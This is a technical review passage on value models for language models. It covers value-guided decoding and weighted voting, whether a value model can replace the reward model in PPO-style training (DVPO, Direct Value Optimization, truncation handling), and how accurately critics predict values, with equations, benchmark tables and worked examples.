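For the smallest policy, the full method gained 26.3 points over a single sample. A plain vote, which uses no value model, accounts for 20.3 of those points. Weighting the votes adds 3.5, and steering adds another 2.5. The last two gains are larger than the uncertainty in each score (1.0 to 1.4 points), and the random-block test also suggests that steering helps.

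*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks, applies the same method to an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its value model has 4 billion parameters and learns from the agent's own attempts, which a grader marks as right or wrong. The loss covers every token the agent wrote and skips the retrieved text. The value at the end of an attempt then serves as an outcome reward model, so it fully replaces the terminal reward.

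At each step, the agent proposes two actions, such as two search queries, and takes the one with the higher value. It repeats this process 17 times and picks the final answer by weighted vote. On BrowseComp-Plus, where each question describes a person or thing that fits several clues, accuracy rose from 59.6% for one ordinary attempt to 70.4%. The weighted vote again did better than the plain vote and best-of-n.

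### Guidance changes the policy

A value model trained on the unguided base policy's outputs makes wrong predictions once guidance begins, because the guided policy now generates the rest of the answer.

Suppose the base policy succeeds 30% of the time from prefix A and 45% of the time from prefix B. From A, it often makes a mistake that guidance would prevent, so with guidance the success rates are 80% from A and 50% from B. A value model trained on the base policy will score B higher, although A is now much better.

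This doesn't contradict the proof by Mudgal and colleagues, which assumes that the base model writes everything after the next token. In practice, guidance continues to the end of the answer.

In *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore collect data more than once. They sample four answers to each prompt from the base policy, score them with a reward model, and train a value model with the Monte Carlo loss. They then sample new answers from the base policy guided by this value model, score those, and train the value model again. Retraining changes the guided policy, so the value model's predictions are still slightly out of date, and the process can be repeated.

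In a dialogue task, the second round raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it only to 3.15. For summaries, the second round raised it only from about 4.25 to 4.3. GPT-4 preferred the guided dialogue responses to the base policy's in 77.5% of comparisons, against 72.5% for DPO, which trains the policy directly on preferences. This result supports guidance in general but doesn't measure the benefit of the second round.

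Every extra round needs the scorer, so a developer who expects to lose access to it must finish all the rounds first. But a mismatched value model can still be useful. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one on answers from a 3B policy and used it to guide that policy and two others, 1B and 8B. The average reward rose by 11.5 to 12.8 points for all three. Mudgal and colleagues also moved a value model to larger base models without retraining it, and it still matched best-of-n.

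### What each method needs

All of these methods need a scorer during training, and none of them needs it to produce an answer afterwards.

| Method | Scorer used in training | Extra model at inference | What the scores do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | Reward model or length formula | Value model, same size as their main policy | Steer |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | Answer key | 1.5B value model | Steer, weight votes |
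| *KARL* | Reference answers | 4B value model | Steer, weight votes |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Reward model, once per round | 1B value model | Steer, rank |
| Zhoubian and colleagues | Program tests | Value model | Steer, rank |
| Sareen and colleagues | Answer key | None | Rank, weight votes |

The amount of compute needed for training varies widely. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained their value model on 128 H100 processors for 24 hours, or about 3,100 processor-hours, in addition to generating 2.5 million completions. Sareen and colleagues trained the policy and verifier together on four older A100 processors for three hours. Their method, RL^V, needs so little compute because it reuses solutions that reinforcement learning has already generated and labelled.

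At inference, most of the computation goes into generating samples, but scoring them also takes some. Wang, Zhou and colleagues put the value model's share at far less than 1%, but they count only one token for each call, though the network has to read the whole text. By their formula, a 1.5B value model needs about 49 trillion operations to read 16,384 tokens, as many as a 1.5B policy needs to write them. With a 14B policy, the value model adds about 11% to the computation. Reading is much faster than writing because the network can process many tokens at once, so the delay is smaller than these figures suggest. But when the policy and the value model are the same size, a comparison at equal computation would give the plain vote about twice as many samples.

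### When a plain vote does as well

When the policy reaches the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, taking more samples makes the correct answer increasingly likely to win a plain vote, so a value model can improve the result only a little. With the 14B policy, the search's average lead over the plain vote was only 1.4 points. On one of the four competitions, AIME 2025, the plain vote scored 67.0% and the search scored 59.6%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the larger policy's solutions differ too much from those used to train the value model.

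Weighting votes with a scorer poorly matched to the policy can also bring little gain over a plain vote. For the 1.5B policy, votes weighted by each of two 7B process reward models scored 39.8% and 41.2%, compared with 39.7% for the plain vote. Both models are several times larger than the value model that reached 43.2%, but neither was trained on the long solutions that this policy writes.

A plain vote fails when the most common answer is wrong. At least one of the 256 samples from the 1.5B policy was correct for 63.9% of problems, so the plain vote missed an available correct answer on about 24% of all problems. The weighted vote recovered 3.5 of those 24 points. Voting also requires answers that can be matched automatically, which rules out essays and most conversation. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a vote on code would need a way to tell whether they do the same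 thing.

Other methods without a value model can handle open-ended answers. In what *KARL* calls parallel thinking, the agent makes several independent attempts, reads their final answers and writes a new one, searching further if necessary. On BrowseComp-Plus, 20 parallel attempts raised the accuracy of a closely related version of the agent from 58.5% to 69.5%, a gain of 11.0 points. Value-guided search gained 10.8 points and finished at 70.4%. The test has 230 questions, so the 0.9-point difference in final accuracy is about two questions.

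## Can a value model replace the reward model during training?

A value model can replace the reward model during training, and one method has trained chatbots this way with good results. But the value model must then supply the reward signal, whereas in ordinary PPO it mainly provides a *baseline* that PPO subtracts from an observed reward.

### A wrong baseline and a wrong signal

A basic policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's weights in the direction

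$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in weights that makes token $a_t$ more likely. At any one state, the baseline contributes nothing to this average:

$$\sum_a p_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid s)\,V(s) = V(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a \mid s)$$
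$$= V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid s) = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This holds for any function $V$, however inaccurate, as long as $V(s)$ doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next.

Suppose the policy continues the earlier prefix, "12 × 15 = 180, and 7 × 8 =", with "56" with probability 0.6, for a reward of 1, or "54" with probability 0.4, for a reward of 0. The table shows how much one sample raises the network's raw score for "56" with a good baseline and with an absurd one.

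| Baseline | Push after sampling "56" | Push after sampling "54" | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 | −1.60 | 3.00 | 0.24 |

The absurd baseline makes single updates about 23 times noisier, but the average is the same.

Suppose nobody can check the answer, and the value model's scores replace the reward. If the model wrongly gives 0.5 to the text ending in "56" and 0.7 to the text ending in "54", the average push toward "56" is 0.24 × (0.5 − 0.7), or about −0.05. The policy learns to answer that 7 × 8 is 54, and sampling more answers makes it learn this error more reliably.

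Shan and colleagues argue on these grounds that value estimates resist reward hacking when used as a baseline. The argument holds exactly only for the basic algorithm. PPO's clipping rule treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a bad baseline can have some effect on a real run.

### Bootstrapping does some of each

Many PPO runs already use the value model partly as a signal. With generalized advantage estimation and no KL penalty, the advantage is

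$$\hat{A}_t = \underbrace{V^{\text{target}}(s_t)}_{\text{signal}} - \underbrace{V(s_t)}_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $V^{\text{target}}(s_t)$ is the mixture of later predictions and the real reward that causes reward decay when λ is below 1. The later predictions describe texts that already contain $a_t$, so they depend on that token and don't cancel. Far from the end of a long answer, they make up almost the whole signal.

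If every prediction were the true value under the current policy, the average update would be the same for any λ, and a lower λ would only reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues keep λ = 0.95 for the policy because the reduced noise speeds up training.

But they also claim that "plugging in an arbitrary value function" adds no bias to the policy gradient, which is wrong as stated. They write the advantage much as above and then correctly remove $V(s_t)$. The remaining terms are partial returns, and by their own definition each one except the last ends with the value model's prediction for a later state, so the arbitrary function is still in the formula.

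Suppose, for example, that the answer ends one token after "56" or "54". The signal for that choice is then 0.05 times the value model's next prediction plus 0.95 times the real reward. If an arbitrary value model outputs 0 after "56" and 100 after "54", the signals are 0.95 and 5, so the average push is 0.24 × (0.95 − 5), or about −0.97. The policy learns the wrong product even though the signal still includes the checker's reward. This is consistent with the failed runs of Yuan and colleagues, who blame the shrinking answers on a badly initialised value model.

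Training the value model with λ = 1 while the policy uses λ = 0.95 probably reduces the total bias, because the value model's targets no longer include its own predictions.

Even a constant error in the value model can bias training when answers differ in length. If every estimate is 0.2 too high, the error adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) to the signal for a token with n tokens after it. That is 0.08 when 10 tokens follow and 0.20 when 100 follow, so overestimates favor tokens that lead to longer answers.

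### Answers that hit the length limit

Training runs usually limit the length of an answer, and an answer that reaches the limit has no ending to score. The developer can count it as a failure or score it with the value model's prediction at the cutoff.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice with simulated robots and small puzzles. They argue that it depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, nothing after the limit counts, and the agent needs to know how much time it has left. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the value model's training target should look past it:

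$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a real ending} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

In one test, a simulated one-legged robot trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the time limit was part of the task and the robot could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance.

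The same reasoning applies to language models. If users will face the same token limit as in training, counting an unfinished answer as a failure is reasonable. If the limit only saves computation during training, counting it as a failure would punish long answers for no good reason. *T2SPO* (2026), a method for training agents, estimates future reward as zero after a true ending and uses the value model's prediction after a cutoff.

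But the hopping robot receives a reward at every step, so its value model only has to estimate the rewards that would follow a long series of real ones. A language model with no KL penalty receives no reward until its answer ends. If an answer is cut off and λ = 1, the advantage of every token is the value model's prediction at the cut minus $V(s_t)$. This includes no observed reward, so the value model has completely replaced the scorer for that answer.

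*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) does this deliberately, updating the policy before its answers are finished. The method assumes the value hardly changes at the cut, so the usual advantage formula works with the cut in place of the end. This assumption fails if the cut falls on a decisive token, such as the "56" or "54" above. With λ below 1, though, most of the resulting error stays within a few dozen tokens of the cut. As a simple precaution, *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) discards the estimates nearest the cut and trains on the rest.

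### DVPO: a frozen value model as the only signal

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Decoupled Value Policy Optimization* (DVPO), a method for reinforcement learning without observed rewards. In the usual process, no new human judgments enter once the reward model is trained, and PPO's value model learns only from the reward model's scores. DVPO therefore trains a value model directly on the original preference data.

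Their data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers from several language models and a score for each answer. The *global value model*, $Q(s, a)$, predicts the final score after the policy adds token $a$ to text $s$. It trains on these targets:

$$Q^{\text{target}}(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) & \text{for } t < T \\ r(s_{T+1}) & \text{for } t = T \end{cases}$$

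This model makes its last prediction after the end token, so unlike PPO's critic, it has a training target for a finished answer. The score is never a direct target for its earlier predictions, which is an extreme case of the reward decay that Yuan and colleagues found in long answers.

The researchers then freeze the value model. The policy answers new prompts, and PPO's clipped objective uses $Q(s_t, a_t)$ as each token's advantage, without subtracting a baseline. Subtracting one would leave the basic policy gradient the same on average and would probably reduce its noise.

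They compared DVPO with PPO, GRPO, ReMax, which like GRPO has no value model, and DPO, which trains directly on preferences. For the first table, they started from base models that they had fine-tuned on example answers. AI judges score MT-Bench out of 10, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 by the percentage of comparisons won.

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | PPO | ReMax | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
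| 3B, MT-Bench | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.23 | 5.46 | 5.73 |
| 3B, Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.19 | 11.54 | 12.02 | 10.86 | 12.33 |
| 8B, MT-Bench | 4.87 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.91 | 5.01 |
| 8B, Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 11.7 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.79 | 11.14 | 9.62 | 10.27 | 11.33 |

The second table starts from two models that already followed instructions well.

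| Model and benchmark | Before RL | PPO | ReMax | GRPO | DPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 6.60 | 6.55 | 6.67 | 6.31 | 6.30 | 6.79 |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 16.3 | 24.7 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 17.11 | 19.62 | 20.55 | 27.19 | 26.80 | 27.43 |
| Llama3 8B, MT-Bench | 6.90 | 7.55 | 7.62 | 7.53 | 7.01 | 7.72 |
| Llama3 8B, Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 36.3 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 39.2 |
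| Llama3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 34.38 | 34.98 | 36.04 | 35.17 | 40.32 | 42.59 |

DVPO has the highest score in every row, but some of the margins mean little. With the 8B base model, it beat PPO by only 0.03, 0.1 and 0.19. The researchers give no error ranges, and one of their tests suggests that MT-Bench is noisy or very sensitive to settings. When they lowered DVPO's KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01 on Llama3 8B, its MT-Bench score rose from 7.72 to 8.50, a bigger change than the gap between any two of the trained methods, while the other two scores fell slightly. They also used the same settings for every method, and PPO might have done better with a coefficient chosen for it. Noise or settings are less likely to explain the larger gaps, such as DVPO's 5.3-point lead over PPO on Arena-Hard with Mistral.

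DVPO also uses less memory and runs faster than PPO, because it trains only one network and doesn't load a reward model. With the 8B base model, PPO used 79 GB of memory on each processor and took 70 seconds per step, while DVPO used 60 GB and took 48 seconds.

However, for the instruction-following models, the value model still learned from an existing reward model's scores. A developer could avoid this by scoring each preferred answer +1 and each rejected one −1. With Mistral 7B, a value model trained this way picked the better of two answers 67.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% for one trained on a reward model's scores.

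### How well the frozen model judges answers

Huang, Wang and colleagues also tested how well their value model scores finished answers, compared with a reward model trained on the same data. They combined the value model's token values into one score per answer. The test used RewardBench, which consists of pairs of answers where one is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the better answer the higher score.

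| Category | Llama3 8B: value model | Llama3 8B: reward model | Mistral 7B: value model | Mistral 7B: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.3 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 93.8 |
| Hard chat | 67.5 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 52.4 |
| Safety | 66.8 | 73.9 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Reasoning | 79.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 60.3 |

The averages are close, at 75.5 and 73.3 for Llama3 and 67.0 and 67.7 for Mistral. But the value model and the reward model would often score responses differently. With Mistral, replacing the reward model lowers the score by 18 points on ordinary chat and raises it by 9 on the hard chat questions.

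A critic left over from PPO was much worse than the global value model at identifying the better of two answers, where guessing gives 50%. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, PPO's Llama3 8B critic was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the global value model. With Mistral, the figures were 57.6% and 64.5%. On prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the Llama3 critic fell to 57.5% and the global value model to 63.3%.

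These figures probably understate how accurately a critic scores its own policy's answers, because PPO trained the critic on one policy's answers and the test used answers from other models. The test also averaged the critic's values over the whole answer, including early tokens, where even a perfect critic could predict little about how the answer will turn out. Huang, Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the last prediction alone. Developers should still expect an old PPO critic to score other models' answers poorly.

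They also show the value model's token-by-token values for two answers to the question "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" The correct answer begins "Beijing is not an island", and the wrong one begins "Beijing is an island". The model gives "not" a value of 0.21 and the wrong answer's "an" a value of −0.48, which seems reasonable. But it also gives "an" a value of −0.46 in the correct answer, right after "not". And the text "Beijing is" gets −0.26 in one answer and −0.62 in the other, although the answers are identical up to that point. The researchers don't explain this gap, which is about half as large as the gap between "not" and "an" that the example is meant to illustrate.

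### The equivalence lemma

To justify skipping the reward model, Huang, Wang and colleagues prove a lemma. Let $Q^\pi$ be the true value under the current policy π, $\tilde{Q}^R$ an estimate worked out from a reward model, and $Q_\psi$ the value model trained directly. The lemma assumes that, on the preference data,

$$|\tilde{Q}^R - Q^\pi| \le \epsilon_Q \quad \text{and} \quad |Q_\psi - Q^\pi| \le \epsilon_Q$$

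It concludes that both estimates give nearly the same policy gradient, and that the difference vanishes as the errors do.

This conclusion mostly restates its assumption, because any two estimates within $\epsilon_Q$ of the truth are within $2\epsilon_Q$ of each other. It is still unclear whether training on preference data produces a value model that accurate, and choosing the better answer 68% of the time doesn't suggest a tiny error.

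The assumption also covers only texts like those in the data, while the gradient averages over texts that the current policy writes. Suppose no answer in the data opens with a certain flattering phrase, the policy uses it in one answer out of 1,000, and the value model overrates it by 0.3. The average error from this phrase is then 0.0003. But the error makes training favour the phrase, and the lemma doesn't limit how much the average error grows as a result. Once half of the answers contain the phrase, it is 0.15.

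A reward model also has to extrapolate to new answers, but a frozen value model has a further problem because $Q^\pi$ changes with the policy. In PPO, the reward model can score the current policy's answers, and the critic learns from those scores. DVPO's value model is frozen, so it can't learn from the new answers. Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed guidance may fail if conditions change a lot, and suggest updating it periodically with new preference data.

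### Rewards don't depend on the policy, but values do

Freezing the value model would be harmless if values stayed the same as the policy changed, but the model has to score unfinished answers during training, and their value depends on the policy. Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that rewards in open-ended tasks depend very little on which policy wrote the answer, but this is true only of finished answers.

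Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *V0*. They gave two language models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, a problem about the smallest distance from the point (1, 1) to certain curves, one of them a circle of radius 2 around the origin. Both models derived the curves correctly in nearly the same words. The larger model then used the fact that the point lies inside the circle and subtracted the point's distance to the origin from the radius, getting 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59. The smaller one switched to trigonometry and didn't reach the answer. They conclude that the same prefix has a value near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the smaller. This conclusion hardly needs more evidence, though the example is a single problem and they don't report repeated attempts from that prefix.

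DVPO's design partly accounts for the policy being trained. Its formulas give the value model a sample of the policy's other answers, from which it could infer how capable the policy is. But Huang, Wang and colleagues describe their training examples as only a prompt, an answer and a score, and elsewhere call the model "policy-agnostic". If its predictions don't depend on the policy, they estimate how well the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers would have finished the text, and DVPO trains the policy to raise those estimates.

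This probably matters less in chat than in mathematics, because whether a chat answer is clear and on topic often shows early, and most competent models would continue the answer in a similar way. DVPO's benchmark gains are all in chat, so they don't show that a frozen value model could train a policy to solve long problems.

### Direct Value Optimization

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, tested values as the training signal for mathematics. Their method treats each reasoning step as one action and adjusts the policy to minimise

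$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\theta_0}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \big[r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]\Big)^2$$

The bracket measures how much a step raises the estimated value, and the loss trains the policy so that its preference for the step matches that increase. In the paper's experiments, β = 0.1 worked best. At that setting, a step that raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6 should become about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. If the estimate wrongly puts the second value at 0.7, the target becomes 7.4 times instead. Errors in $V(s_t)$ also change the target, because the policy has to match the difference itself, so $V(s_t)$ isn't a harmless baseline here.

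Zhang, Cui and colleagues estimated values in two ways. They trained a value model on final results and froze it, and they also used tree search, which checks finished solutions against the answer key and scores each step by the average result of the solutions that include it. Search gave better results and needed no separate network, so they used it for all their main experiments. The table shows accuracy in percent after three rounds, each with new searches by the latest policy.

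| Model | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | Problems from outside the training set (AGIEval-Math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 81.4 → 85.2 | 44.4 → 47.6 | 43.4 → 46.3 |
| Llama3 8B | 74.6 → 80.6 | 22.5 → 26.5 | 23.5 → 27.9 |
| Llama3 70B | 85.4 → 90.7 | 34.9 → 40.3 | 33.8 → 38.9 |

Every final score beat the best of four alternatives, including DPO, by 1.5 to 4 points. These results support training on values, but they are weaker evidence that values can replace the scorer, because the values came from checked answers and the search recalculated them as the policy changed. The policy's accuracy dropped noticeably with shorter searches, which give less accurate values.

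### Value models that only predict a baseline

V0, the value model that Zhang, Yao and colleagues built, avoids the problem by predicting only the policy's chance of success on a prompt. Its only inputs are that prompt, 256 earlier prompts, and a record of whether the current policy solved each earlier one. It never needs retraining as the policy improves, because the record changes instead. On prompts it hadn't seen in training, V0 had a 71% chance of ranking a problem that a 1.5B policy could solve above one that the policy couldn't, compared with 56% for a conventional value model.

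V0 cannot replace a reward model, because it gives every answer to a prompt the same value. It is used to decide which problems should get more attempts during training and which language model should handle a user's question. With GRPO, allocating attempts this way raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.0% to 50.2%. Allocating them by success rates from the previous pass through the data gave 44.6%.

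Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, use the prediction as part of a baseline. GRPO's average-reward baseline is noisy when there are only a few answers to a prompt, so V0.5 mixes that average, $\bar{v}_k$, with V0's prediction $V$:

$$b = w\,\bar{v}_k + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \max\!\big(0,\ (\bar{v}_k - V)^2 - 1/k\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, and each reward is +1 or −1. Suppose V0 predicts 0.2 and the policy writes four answers. If three are correct, the average reward is 0.5. The difference from V0's prediction could easily be luck, so $w$ is 0 and the baseline stays at 0.2. If all four are wrong, the average is −1, $w$ rises to about 0.83 and the baseline drops to about −0.79. The algorithm also samples more answers to that prompt, up to about 16.

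Because $w$ depends on the rewards of the same answers, the baseline no longer cancels exactly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that its average differs from the policy's true average reward by at most $1/\sqrt{k}$. This bound is loose (0.5 for four answers) and applies to the baseline, not the gradient. They also show that the bound on the gradient's noise grows with the baseline's error, so a poor prediction from V0 can still make training less stable. Each advantage still contains the real reward, and a wrong prediction can't give a wrong answer a higher advantage than a right one.

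In tests with a 4B model on six mathematics benchmarks, V0.5 improved on GRPO by more than 10%. Some of that gain may come from other settings, since GRPO ran with a small KL penalty and V0.5 with none. Even without extra sampling, V0.5 with groups of four or eight answers beat GRPO with groups of 16. Training failed to converge with one or two answers per prompt. The average of so few rewards can take only two or three values, so chance often made the algorithm reject a good prediction and rely on the noisy average instead.

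## How accurate are value models when they are checked?

A value model predicts an average reward, so a single finished answer can't show whether a prediction was right. If the model gives a prefix a value of 0.6 and the answer fails, the prediction may still have been correct. Researchers therefore have the policy finish the same prefix many times and compare the prediction with the average reward. On mathematics problems, ordinary PPO critics predict this average poorly and are especially bad at distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

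### Measuring a value by sampling

The researcher picks a prefix $s_t$, samples $K$ continuations from the policy, scores each one with the checker, and averages the scores:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r^{(k)}$$

With rewards of 0 or 1 and a true success rate of $p$, a Monte Carlo estimate from $K$ continuations itself has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At a success rate of 0.5, 256 continuations give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so roughly 95% of such estimates fall within 6 points of the truth. At the same success rate, the standard error is 4.4 points with 128 continuations and 12.5 points with 16, the most that some studies have the compute to run. The error shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Averaging over thousands of prefixes still allows a fair comparison between two value models, because the noise affects both.

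### PPO's value network in 2024

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers used PPO to train a 7B model on competition mathematics and estimated the value of each reasoning step from 256 continuations. They counted the value network's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. The network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%. Their own method, also called VinePPO, replaces the value network with an average over nine fresh continuations, and its estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time.

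The 0.05 margin favours easy cases. The average of nine continuations can be 4/9 or 5/9, but it cannot fall within 0.05 of one half. The sampled estimates must therefore have been accurate mostly on prefixes from which the policy almost always succeeded or almost always failed. PPO's network made mistakes even on these prefixes, often giving high values where the policy almost always failed and low values where it almost always succeeded.

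The value network was also poor at ranking next steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so only slightly more often than chance.

The network's error grew as the reasoning went on, so it was least accurate close to the terminal reward, where accuracy matters most for the substitution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but not for later steps, which are more varied. There is also a simpler reason to expect this pattern. Suppose the policy solves a problem 60% of the time and the network outputs 0.6 at every step. That output is exactly right at the bare prompt, but it is off by about 0.4 or 0.6 near the end, when the answer is either almost certainly right or almost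 certainly wrong.

The last predictions were the worst even though the runs used λ = 1, which trains every position on the real reward. This weakens the argument that a value model's last predictions deserve the most trust because they have the most reliable targets.

*Explained variance*, the usual measure of a critic's accuracy, had not revealed the problem. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the overall average, and PPO's value networks scored between 0.7 and 0.9. But if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4, because some problems are easy and others nearly impossible, an explained variance of 0.8 still leaves a typical error of 0.4 × √0.2, or about 0.18. That error is too large for comparing steps, because most steps barely changed the chance of success.

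These errors slowed training. When sampled averages replaced the value network and nothing else changed, the 7B model reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the steps. It also needed about a third less time, even though each step took up to twice as long.

### Knowing the problem but missing the steps

Later tests suggest that critics mostly learn how hard each problem is. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic on answers from a fixed 1.5B policy and tested it on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. On problems the critic hadn't seen, its average error was 0.161. Ignoring the prefix and predicting the average reward of 40 answers to the same problem gave an error of 0.164. On science questions the critic did slightly worse than this average, with an error of 0.220 against 0.215. The reference values came from only 20 continuations each,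 so part of each error is sampling noise.

Predicting a problem's difficulty is useful, particularly when no scorer is available to mark 40 answers. But the prediction can't help choose between answers to the same problem, because the difficulty is the same for all of them.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this pattern *value flattening*. They tracked values within individual answers from a 4B policy by sampling 128 to 256 continuations at each of 19 points. These sampled values often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's predictions hardly changed. As training continued, the critic became better at separating successful answers from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

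Li and colleagues blame part of this on the loss. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, every position in an answer has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $\bar v$ is the average prediction over the answer, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \text{variance of the predictions}$$

For a correct answer with predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the first part is 0.16 and the second is about 0.03. Setting all three predictions to 0.6 would remove the second part, so minimizing the error on each answer pushes its predictions closer together.

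Despite this pull, the loss is lowest at the true values, not at flat predictions. But a long prefix usually occurs only once in training, so the critic gets one outcome for it and has to infer the rest from similar text.

To fix this, Li and colleagues applied the value loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answer, plus a fourth near the end of very long answers. This reduced the critic's error at the first three positions by 36%, 11% and 21%. The 4B policy's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, and an 8B policy's from 48.5% to 50.5%. However, three randomly chosen positions gave the 4B policy only 36.6%, although they limit the pull just as much, so the loss is not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also point to neighbouring positions, which produce nearly identical updates because they share almost all their text.

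### Up or down?

*TPPO* (Wang et al.) tested whether a PPO critic correctly predicts the direction of changes in value, which it could do even if the values themselves were inaccurate. At each of five points during the training of an 8B policy, the paper took 512 answers, estimated the value by sampling at nine positions from 10% to 90% of the way through, and compared neighbouring positions. The critic agreed with the sampled estimates about the direction of the change 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, where random guessing would score 50%. In one example, the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution cut the chance of success by 99 points, but the critic predicted a rise of about 4 points.

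Sampling noise explains some of the disagreement. With 128 continuations at each position, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of up to 6 points, so even a perfect critic would often seem wrong about small changes. But noise alone can't reduce a good critic's accuracy to chance. In a separate test with a fixed policy, an ordinary critic scored 50.5% on all changes and only 51.2% on those larger than one standard error.

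Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic around Bayes' rule. With a reward of 0 or 1, each new token is a piece of evidence about whether the answer will succeed. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.5, and the next token appears in 60% of the continuations that succeed and 20% of those that fail. The token is three times as common among successes, so the odds of success go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the value rises to 0.75. In logarithms, this multiplication becomes an addition:

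$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. The TPPO critic outputs one number $f(s_i)$ per position, adds up the numbers so far, and turns the total into a probability:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big)$$

The network trains on the final outcome with the cross-entropy loss. Each increment affects all the later values, so the errors in all of those values are used to train it. The Bayesian equation is exact for the true values, but it doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right increments.

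The new critic predicted the direction of change only slightly better than chance. With the policy fixed and the same loss for both designs, its accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 50.7% for the other design. On changes larger than one standard error, its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 51.1%.

If the new critic replaced the terminal reward, a finished answer's score would be the sum of many trained increments and one untrained increment. This is an advantage over an ordinary critic, whose whole output at the end token is untrained. But Wang and colleagues also found that the new critic's error grew towards the end of an answer, though it stayed below the PPO critic's.

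### Why the task scores rose so much more

Although direction accuracy improved only slightly, the policies' average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4B model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8B model.

One possible reason is that direction accuracy gives every change the same weight. If six changes in 100 are decisive, a critic that gets all six right and guesses the other 94 scores only about 53%. The filter Wang and colleagues used removes noisy changes but doesn't weight the rest by size, so their figures aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

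A higher task score is weak evidence that a critic could judge answers without a scorer, mainly because these runs used λ = 1. That setting makes the critic only a baseline, so its errors mainly add noise. A critic can therefore help by getting the general level of the values right, even if it can't identify which step mattered. On AIME problems, the TPPO critic's values were closer to the sampled values at every position tested. Its policy also had smaller gradients and kept its answers more varied, which suggests steadier training.

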